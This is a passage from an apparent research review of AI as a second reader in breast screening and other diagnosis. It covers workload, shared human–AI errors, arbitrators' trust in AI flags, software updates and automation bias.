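Missing information in archived cases can make the AI look less accurate than it is. A woman whom both readers cleared had no further tests, so if the AI flags her and she has a cancer that nobody diagnosed during follow-up, the flag counts as a false alarm. Sharma and colleagues argue that their detection figures for the AI are therefore minimums.

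### How much work the AI saves

Sharma and colleagues used 275,900 mammograms taken between 2009 and 2019 at seven British and Hungarian sites, with equipment from four manufacturers. They replaced the second reader with an AI system made by Kheiron Medical Technologies. Sensitivity fell from 86.1% to 83.9% in the UK and from 88.8% to 87.5% in Hungary. The recall rate stayed at 3.8% in the UK and fell from 9.2% to 7.8% in Hungary. They called the AI's detection "non-inferior" under a test that allowed a relative loss of up to 10%. The UK loss was about 2%, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

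Arbitrations rose from 3.3% of cases to 12.3%. The AI cleared about 90% of healthy British women, while first readers cleared 95% to 97%. The original second readers could also see the first reader's opinion, which may have kept disagreements between human readers low.

The saving in work depends on how long an arbitration takes. If it takes as long as *k* ordinary readings, two humans need the equivalent of 2 + 0.033*k* readings per case, and one human with the AI needs 1 + 0.123*k*. The AI saves 44.8% of the work if an arbitration takes as long as one ordinary reading and 30.0% if it takes as long as four, which are the two ends of the range that Sharma and colleagues reported. The saving disappears when an arbitration takes as long as about 11 readings.

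Kelly and colleagues tested a Google system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services, again with the AI as second reader. Human readings before arbitration fell from 249,916 to 133,943, including second readings of cases the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reader time fell by 32.1%. The table shows the change in reader time for both studies under other assumptions about the length of an arbitration.

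| Length of one arbitration, in ordinary readings | Work saved, Sharma and colleagues | Work saved, Kelly and colleagues |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45% | 43% |
| 4 | 30% | 35% |
| 5 | 25% | 32% |
| 8 | 12% | 25% |
| 12 | 3% more work | 17% |

The NHS estimate depends less on this assumption because the AI added fewer than 4 arbitrations per 100 women, compared with 9 in the earlier study.

Norwegian figures suggest that arbitration by a group may take more staff time than five readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) gives a mean of 41 seconds for a reading and 2 minutes 12 seconds for a consensus discussion between two or three radiologists. One discussion therefore takes as much staff time as 6 to 10 readings. But the extra arbitrations that an AI creates may be unusually quick. In GEMINI, the Aberdeen study, de Vries and colleagues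 found that about 90% took no longer than a routine reading.

Even a large saving in reading time may make little difference to a department. Hovda and colleagues estimated that reading screening mammograms takes up 9% of the working time of radiologists at Norwegian breast centres, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would free about 4.5%. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than the AI saved.

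### Cancers found by one pair of readers and missed by the other

Kelly and colleagues used the same strict standard as Warren and colleagues, which counts next-round cancers. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Replacing the second reader with the AI raised the number of cancers flagged before arbitration from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women at services that arbitrate every recall, and from 8.5 to 10.2 at those that arbitrate only disagreements.

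This increase came from 231 cancers that the human and AI together detected and human double reading missed, offset by 40 that only double reading detected. Of the 231, 215 (93%) were high risk, meaning invasive or high-grade in situ, compared with 35 of the 40 (88%). With only 40 cancers in one group, the difference could easily be due to chance, though Kelly and colleagues suggest that the AI shifts detection towards more dangerous cancers.

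The 231 cancers are also less certain gains than they seem, because neither human flagged them and they were diagnosed only later, between screens or at the next round. Nobody knows how many of them tests at the time would have found, particularly where the AI had marked the wrong spot. Still, 231 is almost six times 40, so the AI would probably increase detection unless arbitrators dismissed a large majority of its extra finds. But a service that made the change would miss some dangerous cancers that its current readers flag.

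### Cancers that both miss

Parallel errors are harder to count, because a cancer that both the human readers and the AI miss enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it later. Interval cancers provide the best evidence. The next table compares the AI with the original screening process, including arbitration. Its last column gives the number of cancers that both would have missed if their misses had been independent.

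| Study | Both detected | Only screening detected | Only AI flagged | Both missed | Both missed, if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sharma and colleagues | 2,037 | 273 | 111 | 262 | 74 |
| Elhakim and colleagues, sensitive setting | 1,162 | 317 | 139 | 423 | 204 |
| Kelly and colleagues, without next-round cancers | about 800 | about 76 | about 84 | about 252 | 91 |

Shared misses were two to three and a half times as common as they would be if human and AI misses were independent. Using the covariance formula in the previous section, the correlation between the misses is 0.5 to 0.7, well above the 0.3 in the worked example.

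Part of this correlation arises because some interval cancers grow after screening or leave no visible sign on the mammogram, so neither a human nor an AI could have found them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine 119 Swiss cases, and the radiologists found no sign of cancer in 82. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a similar review of 46 cancers in women screened with a form of mammography that images the breast in layers. The radiologists classed 19 as truly negative at screening, 8 as missed, and the other 19 as showing minimal signs. Therefore, only some of the cancers in the "both missed" column are avoidable parallel errors.

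The overlap also depends on the AI's threshold. According to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, 38% of Norwegian interval cancers were in the tenth of examinations that the AI scored highest, but only about 8% were in the top hundredth. A service that raises the threshold to reduce arbitrations will have more cancers that both the AI and the human readers miss.

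On the other hand, the table understates shared misses because it counts flags in the wrong place as successes. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports on 18 interval cancers in women with previous breast surgery or markers left by a biopsy. The AI gave 10 of them an intermediate or high score but marked the cancer in only 3.

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, looked more directly at whether humans and AI struggle with the same cancers. They studied 729 Australian cancer cases in which two readers had reported the woman's previous mammogram as normal. Experts reviewed the earlier images and judged that the readers had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of cases. Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the others. The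 models also did worse when two radiologists had marked a cancer in different places. The better model's sensitivity was 95.5% when the radiologists' marks agreed almost perfectly and 90.8% when they agreed poorly.

These gaps are modest. The 83% is far higher than the 25% to 30% of interval cancers flagged by the AI systems in the table, possibly because the experts had picked out cancers that were visible. But the paper does not make clear whether the models read the earlier images or the later ones, on which screening had found the cancer. If they read the later ones, the 83% shows that the cancers were still somewhat hard to detect, but not that AI would have caught them when the readers missed them.

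Some cancers seem to be hard to detect for only the AI or only human readers. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025), 14 radiologists examined 26 cancers on which an AI and earlier readers had differed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those human readers missed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, seven of the eight cancers the AI missed appeared as simple masses. The 15 that at least one human first reader missed were more varied, and four of them appeared only as an asymmetry or a denser area. Both samples are too small for a screening service to use them to decide which cancers it can trust its AI to detect.

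### An audit of paired errors

Shared errors can differ between hospitals, so Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure them on its own cases before adopting a large language model. The clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then gives a fixed version of the model the same information and scores both answers against a reference standard. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

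| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, or 2.1 times as often. Accuracy alone does not show this overlap, since two models can both be 90% accurate even if one fails on the cases clinicians find difficult and the other catches the clinicians' mistakes.

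Scoring the answers is harder here than in mammography, where biopsies and cancer registers eventually show whether most patients had cancer. A hospital would need people to decide whether each diagnosis and plan was right. Amoei and colleagues also want a stricter limit for cases that could lead to serious harm. If such harm occurs in about 1% of cases, even a sample of 1,000 would include only about 10.

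The hospital should decide in advance how much overlap it will accept. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, rejecting a model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as independence predicts. This limit is extremely strict, since it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.02 at the error rates in their example. The hard-case example in the previous section would fail, with shared errors 2.3 times as common as independence predicts. Amoei and colleagues themselves mention a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a computer program failed together substantially more often than independence predicted.

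The audit also needs many cases. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the hospital must score more cases or restrict where it uses the model. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000. Few hospitals could score 20,000 cases, so a looser limit would be more practical.

They call the framework conceptual and acknowledge that they have not measured whether errors stay independent when clinicians and the model interact in a deployed workflow. They know of no hospital that has published such a table for a language model and its own unaided clinicians. They recommend repeating the audit with clinicians using the model, and again after any significant version change.

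### When the software or the images change

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why a new version of an AI system needs a new audit. It compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a widely studied mammography system, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 642 with version 1.7. The number of interval cancers given the highest score barely changed, from 90 to 89 of 200.

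However, the update changed which interval cancers received the highest score, with 23 gaining it and 24 losing it. Both radiologists had originally scored 20 of those 24 as normal. If a service used the highest score as its threshold, the updated AI would also miss these 20 cancers, which the earlier version could have sent to arbitration, and they would become parallel errors. The 23 newly flagged cancers roughly offset this loss in number, but they were in different women.

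Shared false alarms increased too. The Norwegian readers had recalled 3,071 women who turned out not to have cancer. The old version gave the highest score to 774 of them and the new version to 963, although the share of all examinations with that score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Under the discordant-only rule, more women without cancer would therefore go straight to further tests.

An AI's performance can also change when its software stays the same. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect care. They had set its thresholds using images from about 2016. At the two services, the AI recommended recall for 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer mammography machines were one likely cause of the AI's high rates. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds,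 and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the AI had been in clinical use, the services would have had far more arbitrations in the first weeks than the archived cases had led them to expect.

### How people respond to the AI

The human opinions in an archive come from people who worked without the AI. First readers knew that a colleague would also look at the images, and they might become more or less careful if software replaced that colleague. Arbitrators knew that another clinician had found something suspicious. They might take an AI's flag less seriously, especially after seeing many false ones, or they might trust it too much and recall more healthy women.

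Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume arbitrators would make the same decisions after seeing the AI's opinion. Warren and colleagues note that simulated arbitration cannot fully predict how people will weigh a human opinion against an AI's. The gain from the 231 extra cancers in the NHS study depends on how arbitrators would decide. If they accepted all 40 of the cancers that only the human pair detected but dismissed about five in six of the 231, the gain would disappear.

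## Reader experiments: what arbitrators do when the AI disagrees

In studies of archived cases, researchers have to guess whether arbitrators would accept a cancer that only the AI had flagged. Warren and colleagues tested this experimentally by having practising screening readers arbitrate thousands of old cases under their own centres' rules.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers began with mammograms from the 50,000 women at the two London centres. They removed 4,354 women whose images the AI, a Google system, could not process, for example because of breast implants or extra views, and 44 whose records were incomplete or contradictory. This left 45,602 women.

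Every remaining woman went through two versions of the screening process. In the human arm, the researchers used the two original readers' decisions. In the AI arm, they replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. They then applied each centre's rule, sending only disagreements to arbitration at one centre and every recall at the other. This produced 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm, or 8,732 in total. Some women needed arbitration in both arms, so they are counted twice.

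Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers arbitrated in pairs, on their usual workstations but outside working hours. They had between 3 and 36 years of experience, and only one had used AI before. They prepared with a ten-minute video, 100 cases from another centre that showed the AI's decision alongside the true outcome, and a pilot of 28 cases.

The pairs worked through batches of ten cases that mixed the two arms. They looked first at the current mammograms and any from the previous screening round, then at the paperwork. In the human arm, the paperwork gave both original readers' opinions. In the AI arm, it gave only the first reader's opinion, and the AI's boxes appeared on the images at the same time. Each pair agreed on a decision and, if they chose recall, drew a box around the area they wanted investigated.

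Research radiographers had copied out the old paperwork by hand so that the pairs could not see the original arbitrators' decisions. The pairs also arbitrated the human arm afresh. This precaution was important because people may decide differently when no patient is waiting, and any such effect would then apply to both arms. The study's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (2022), describes this part as simulated use of the AI. The pairs made real judgements, but they made them years after the screening and did not affect anyone's care.

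### Accuracy and workload after arbitration

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI arm would be non-inferior if it was less than 5 percentage points worse on each measure, and it passed easily. That margin is generous, since it would allow the AI arm to miss about 36 more of the study's 723 cancers than the human arm. However, the confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better with AI, so a loss of that size is very unlikely.

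The sensitivities look low because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those that the original screening did not find. That screening found only 352 of the 723 cancers, a sensitivity of 48.7%. Another 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were found at the next screening round, about three years later. Some of these 371 later cancers probably left no visible sign on the first mammogram.

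Replacing the second reader with AI halved ordinary readings but increased arbitrations. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 (142%) at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%) at the centre that arbitrates every recall. The AI was about equally accurate at both centres. The increase was smaller at the second mainly because its human readers already sent so many women to arbitration.

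Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Under the same assumption, the paper's counts of readings and arbitrations give smaller savings, about 33% and 34%. Women whose images the AI could not process would also still need two human readers.

The first centre's recall rate also fell, from 4.3% to 3.7%, while the second centre's hardly changed. The first centre arbitrated only the cases on which its readers disagreed, so a false alarm raised by both readers skipped arbitration. A human and the AI probably agree on fewer false alarms than two humans do, so more healthy women had their cases arbitrated before any recall.

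### What happened to the early detections

Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and 34.0% of the next-round cancers, at least about twice as many as the human arm. After arbitration, 8.8% and 8.1% were still flagged. The table shows the numbers of women, calculated from the published percentages.

| When the cancer was diagnosed | All cancers | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
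|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screening rounds | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm. Afterwards the difference was 9, which could easily be due to chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that using the AI as second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

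Every woman in the top row had gone on to further tests after the original screening, yet the new pairs dismissed 26 of the 352 in the human arm. They also recalled 21 women whose cancers the original process had not diagnosed. The comparison is a little unfair to the new pairs, because a cancer is in the top row only if the original decision was to recall. Even so, two groups of qualified arbitrators can evidently find somewhat different cancers from much the same evidence. A simulation that gives each case one fixed arbitration result omits this variation.

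### The 93 cancers that the pairs dismissed

In 93 of the women with cancer, the AI had recommended recall but the pair decided against it. Screening had originally found 13 of these cancers, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. To find out why the pair decided against recall, Warren and colleagues compared the AI's boxes with the true position of the cancer, which experts had marked for 84 of the women.

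| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---:|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One cancer but not another in the same woman | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

In the 36 women whose cancer the AI had not marked, the pair may well have been right about the tissue it did mark. As in Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI's flag counted as correct even if it marked the wrong place. Across the whole study, the AI flagged 27% of women with interval cancers and 29% of those with next-round cancers, but marked the cancer itself in only 16% and 15%.

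False marks may also have made correct ones less convincing. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. A pair who have just rejected one mark as plainly wrong might pay less attention to the next, though the researchers did not test this.

Earlier mammograms may also have led arbitrators to dismiss the AI's flags. Arbitrators routinely compare old and new images because a spot that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, although a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged. This AI uses only the new images. Earlier images were available for 75.3% of the 93 women, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Where they were available, the pairs reported that the earlier images had changed their decision in 65.7% of the dismissed cancers and 60.0% of all arbitrated cases in that arm. This difference is small,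 so the comparison with earlier images can explain only some of the dismissals.

Finally, the AI gave no reasons. It drew a box without naming what it had found or indicating how suspicious it was, whereas a human reader can note on the paperwork that a cluster of calcium specks looks irregular or that a mass has grown. The pairs were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all AI-arm arbitrations, so they mostly thought the AI was wrong rather than being undecided.

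Of the 21 readers who completed a survey afterwards, 15 "somewhat trusted" the AI system, 4 trusted it moderately, 1 trusted it very much and 1 not at all. Twelve thought it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve thought it unreliable when earlier images were available.

The arbitrators may have been prejudiced against software, and results from live screening in Sweden fit that explanation. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that consensus meetings recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, although the women recalled after an AI flag were much more likely to have cancer. Alternatively, the signs the AI picks up may be less obvious to a radiologist, as the researchers acknowledge in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Neither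 study can separate the two explanations, because the arbitrators always knew which flags were the AI's.

### Finding the few true cancers

The pairs were often right to overrule the AI. It flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and the pairs overruled it for 2,307 of them, about 25 for each of the 93 cancers they wrongly dismissed. If they had accepted every flag they overruled, the recall rate in the AI arm would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%. The extra recalls would have found at most 93 more cancers, and probably fewer, since tests might have missed cancers that the AI had not located.

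Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the research, respond to the 93 dismissals by calling for more work on building trust and explaining the AI's results. Trust alone would probably achieve little. The AI flagged about 105 of the 371 later cancers, and the pairs dismissed 80 of those flags (76%), along with 74% of its flags on women without cancer. So for cancers that screening had not originally found, the pairs were no more likely to accept a correct flag than a false one. Arbitrators who only trusted the AI more would have recalled more women with cancer and more without it. To do better, they needed some way to distinguish correct flags from false ones.

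The pairs failed to distinguish these groups partly because of how the groups arose. The easily recognised cancers were mostly among the 352 that screening had already found, and the pairs dismissed only 13 of those that the AI had flagged. The remaining cancers were ones that people had already either not seen or judged harmless.

The later cancers were also very rare. Of the 8,732 arbitrations, 8,148 concerned women without cancer. At that rate, about half of all batches of ten would contain no cancer at all. Most of the other 584 concerned cancers that screening had found. At most 175 concerned the later cancers, so the pairs saw at least 46 cases without cancer for each of these. A pair that recognised 80% of the later cancers and wrongly recalled only 20% of the women without cancer would still recall about 12 such women for each later cancer it caught. An AI that adds many doubtful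 cases lowers the share of cases with cancer further. In live screening, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this share fell from 7.5% to 5.1% of consensus cases when the AI's extra cases were added.

Readers also seem to become much readier to recall women when they expect to see cancer more often. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares two sets of readings of the same 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. When the examinations were scattered through ordinary screening, radiologists flagged 34% of them. In a reader study where every second case was cancer, radiologists without AI flagged 59%. Sensitivity was higher in the reader study than in ordinary screening (84% versus 64%), but specificity was lower (67% versus 96%).

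For this reason, small studies with many cancers are weak evidence of how arbitrators would behave in a screening service. In an earlier experiment, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography*, five pairs of readers examined 278 cases, 90 of them with cancer. Using AI as the second reader raised sensitivity by 7.6% and lowered specificity by 3.4%. The readers also had ultrasound images, and they arbitrated differently from British services. Warren and colleagues kept cancer almost as rare as in ordinary screening, so their less impressive result is a better guide to practice.

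The result still comes from people who were new to AI and knew that nothing depended on their answers. With experience, arbitrators could get better at recognising the AI's correct flags, or they could get so used to its false alarms that they dismiss more flags overall, including correct ones. The AI was also trained mostly on images from one manufacturer, Hologic, whose machines took 94% of the mammograms in the study. For Siemens images, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower in the AI arm than in the human arm, but only 35 women with cancer had Siemens images, and the difference could be due to chance.

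### Shared errors in eye photographs

A retinal screening study, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026), shows a different limit on arbitration. It simulated the arbitrations from opinions specialists had already given, so the disputed cases never went to a panel.

The researchers used 6,904 fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, from 2,593 patients at a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had each checked every photograph for age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which damages the centre of the retina; diabetic retinopathy, which damages its blood vessels; and retinal vein occlusion, a blocked vein. The specialists had not seen the AI's output or each other's answers. The researchers compared the AI's answer with one specialist's and used a second specialist's answer to settle any difference,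 much as Berger and colleagues did with skin lesions. This method shows how often human judgement could correct the AI if nobody influenced anybody else, but not how an arbitrator would react to the AI's opinion.

The AI's threshold was set low to catch as much disease as possible. The ranges in the table cover the three possible pairs of specialists.

| Disease | Sensitivity, three humans | Sensitivity, AI and two humans | AI false alarms corrected | AI misses corrected |
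|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2% to 95.0% | 230 to 338 of 358 | 2 to 20 of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9% to 96.8% | 65 to 70 of 72 | 17 to 20 of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.2% | 98.5% to 99.4% | 490 to 492 of 492 | 0 to 1 of 2 |

The process corrected most of the AI's false alarms but far fewer of its misses, because both specialists had to see the disease that the AI had missed. Baek and colleagues note that arbitration can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. The specialists often missed macular degeneration themselves, so the process corrected at most 20 of the AI's 67 misses for that disease.

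Results for the same disease depended heavily on which specialists took part. About 14% of the photographs showed macular degeneration by the study's reference standard, but the three specialists reported it in 17.4%, 7.8% and 12.5%. Both combinations that included the first specialist were more sensitive than the all-human process, but specificity fell from almost 100% to about 98%. When the AI worked with the other two, they mostly overruled its extra detections and sensitivity did not improve. As in the London experiment, a sensitive AI added little when the arbitrators had a higher threshold for reporting disease.

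For all three diseases, the process with AI needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 without it. The accuracy figures warrant more caution because the specialists' own answers helped set the reference standard. If all three specialists made the same mistake, it counted as correct, and the AI was marked wrong for disagreeing. This favours the human process and hides the errors that arbitration is least able to correct. The researchers also excluded photographs that the senior ophthalmologist could not classify, and two of the four researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software.

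### Ways to design the arbitration step

Neither study compared different ways of running arbitration. Warren and colleagues tested one arrangement, in which the pairs knew which opinion was the AI's, saw its boxes without scores or reasons, and were not told what later happened to the women. Other arrangements remain proposals, some supported by simulations or by experiments with single readers.

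Warren and colleagues say they could not hide which opinion was the AI's, because the AI's boxes were on the images and the human opinion was on paper. A service could in principle redraw both in the same style, and an experiment that did so would show whether arbitrators reject flags because software made them. But an arbitrator who knows that the AI does not use earlier images has a good reason to check them, and can't make that adjustment without knowing which opinion is the AI's.

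A milder option is to delay the information. Baek and colleagues recommend that every reader record an independent judgement before seeing anyone else's, and that the system keep both the first answer and any revision. Cooper and colleagues found that second readers tend to repeat a recall decision when they can see it, and arbitrators may be influenced in the same way. The London pairs looked at the mammograms before the opinions but recorded only their final decision, so nobody can tell how often the AI's opinion changed it.

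Warren and colleagues propose giving each box the AI draws a confidence value, which might help arbitrators separate a strong suspicion from a marginal one. There is a little evidence that readers respond to such numbers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three boxes, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of ten readers had wrongly marked something without the AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. But this was a single case with readers working alone, and a low score beside a faint cancer could reassure them just as much.

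The AI could be required to give reasons, such as whether it found a mass or a calcification. A version that compared old and new images could also point to a change. *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) found that the form of an explanation affects how well physicians perform and how much they trust the system. An explanation that increases trust without improving judgement would lead to more recalls of healthy women along with the extra cancers detected.

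Arbitrators could also give reasons. The London pairs said whether they were satisfied with the AI and whether earlier images had changed their decision, but they did not have to explain why they rejected a box. A short note would let the service distinguish a box in the wrong place from a correctly marked cancer that looked benign. The first problem calls for better software, and the second for better evidence or training.

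**Feeding back outcomes.** Warren and colleagues suggest telling arbitrators how the AI's flags turned out, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a similar proposal for teaching with cases where people and AI disagreed. Ordinary feedback could easily teach arbitrators the wrong lesson, that dismissing the AI is nearly always right, because 96% of the 2,400 AI flags that the London pairs dismissed were on women without cancer. The exceptions also take time to appear, since 80 of the 93 dismissed cancers emerged only between rounds or at the next one. Useful feedback would require collecting these cases over several years and showing arbitrators the original images again, with the cancer's position marked.

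When the AI is almost certain, a service could skip arbitration and send the case straight to recall, so that nobody can dismiss the flag. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated using AI as a second reader or as a high-confidence filter, which raised sensitivity by 1.9% to 2.5% and specificity by up to 0.6%. No arbitrator took part in those simulations, and patients may object to the filter. AJMC, a healthcare news outlet, reports that 19% of recalls would involve no radiologist under a Dutch proposal to let the AI decide when it is certain, although many women want at least one radiologist to look at their images.

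Direct recall would probably catch few of the cancers that arbitrators now dismiss. It works for cancers with very high AI scores, but only about 8% of interval cancers in the Norwegian archive described earlier had scores in the top 1%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* reports a proposal to use a score threshold to decide which women with high scores but no visible sign of cancer should have supplementary imaging. Arbitrators could then ask for more evidence when they cannot judge a flag from the mammogram alone. The number of extra scans would depend on the threshold, and a screening service would need to know how many cancers those scans find before offering them routinely.

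## Experiments on who judges first and what each side sees

Experiments on the order of reading test what clinicians gain and lose by recording a judgement before they see the AI's. They also show that a language model given the clinician's opinion tends to repeat it, so the AI should also produce its judgement before it receives the clinician's.

### How a wrong suggestion changes a reading

Clinicians who see the AI's answer early are prone to anchoring as well as automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer, whether it came from a machine, a colleague or an earlier report. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a radiologist who is worried about faint spikes around a lump, sees that the AI scored the lump as low risk, and reports it as probably benign. A biopsy later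 shows an invasive cancer.

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), shows how strong the effect can be. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They also saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

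| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The effect is probably smaller in practice, since a system in clinical use would make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and readers there know that a patient depends on them. Part of each gap also comes from correct suggestions that helped the readers.

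Later work found that experience can give better protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers checked scans of the brain's arteries from 20 cases for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure rests on only 30 readings. The task may also explain why experience helped more here than with BI-RADS ratings, because an expert can check a marked artery closely, whereas the choice between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of opinion.

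An AI can also mislead readers by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms, a set with an unusually large number of AI errors. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Readers who see the AI's marks can therefore miss the same cancers it does. If they had recorded their answers before seeing the marks, many of these cancers would have gone to arbitration as disagreements.

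Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, but those given deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert. This is a reason to hide colleagues' opinions as well as the AI's.

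### Three comparisons of the order

Most trials compare using AI with not using it, which cannot show whether it matters who judges first. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it, but no group recorded an answer before seeing the AI's. Three other experiments compared the two orders directly.

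Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with each X-ray from the start. The other eight recorded their findings before seeing the output and could then revise them. The reference standard was the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists, and the researchers favoured X-rays on which those radiologists had disagreed when choosing which to include.

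In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases based on real patients, along with a version of GPT-4 customised for diagnosis. Twenty-seven could see the system's analysis before they answered. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary sources such as Google and PubMed, and then pasted their answers into the system. It returned its own analysis and compared it with theirs, and the physicians then revised or kept their answers. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

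In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had doctors diagnose 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders with PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature. Five junior specialists first diagnosed each case alone, then reviewed PULSE's answer and diagnosed the case again. Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start. The paper does not describe random assignment to the two groups.

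| Study and measure | AI alone | AI from the start | Human first, then AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fogliato and colleagues, findings judged correctly | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, average score | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| Huang and colleagues, leading diagnosis correct | 57% | 45% to 60% (specialists), 49% to 62% (residents) | 48% to 56% (specialists) |

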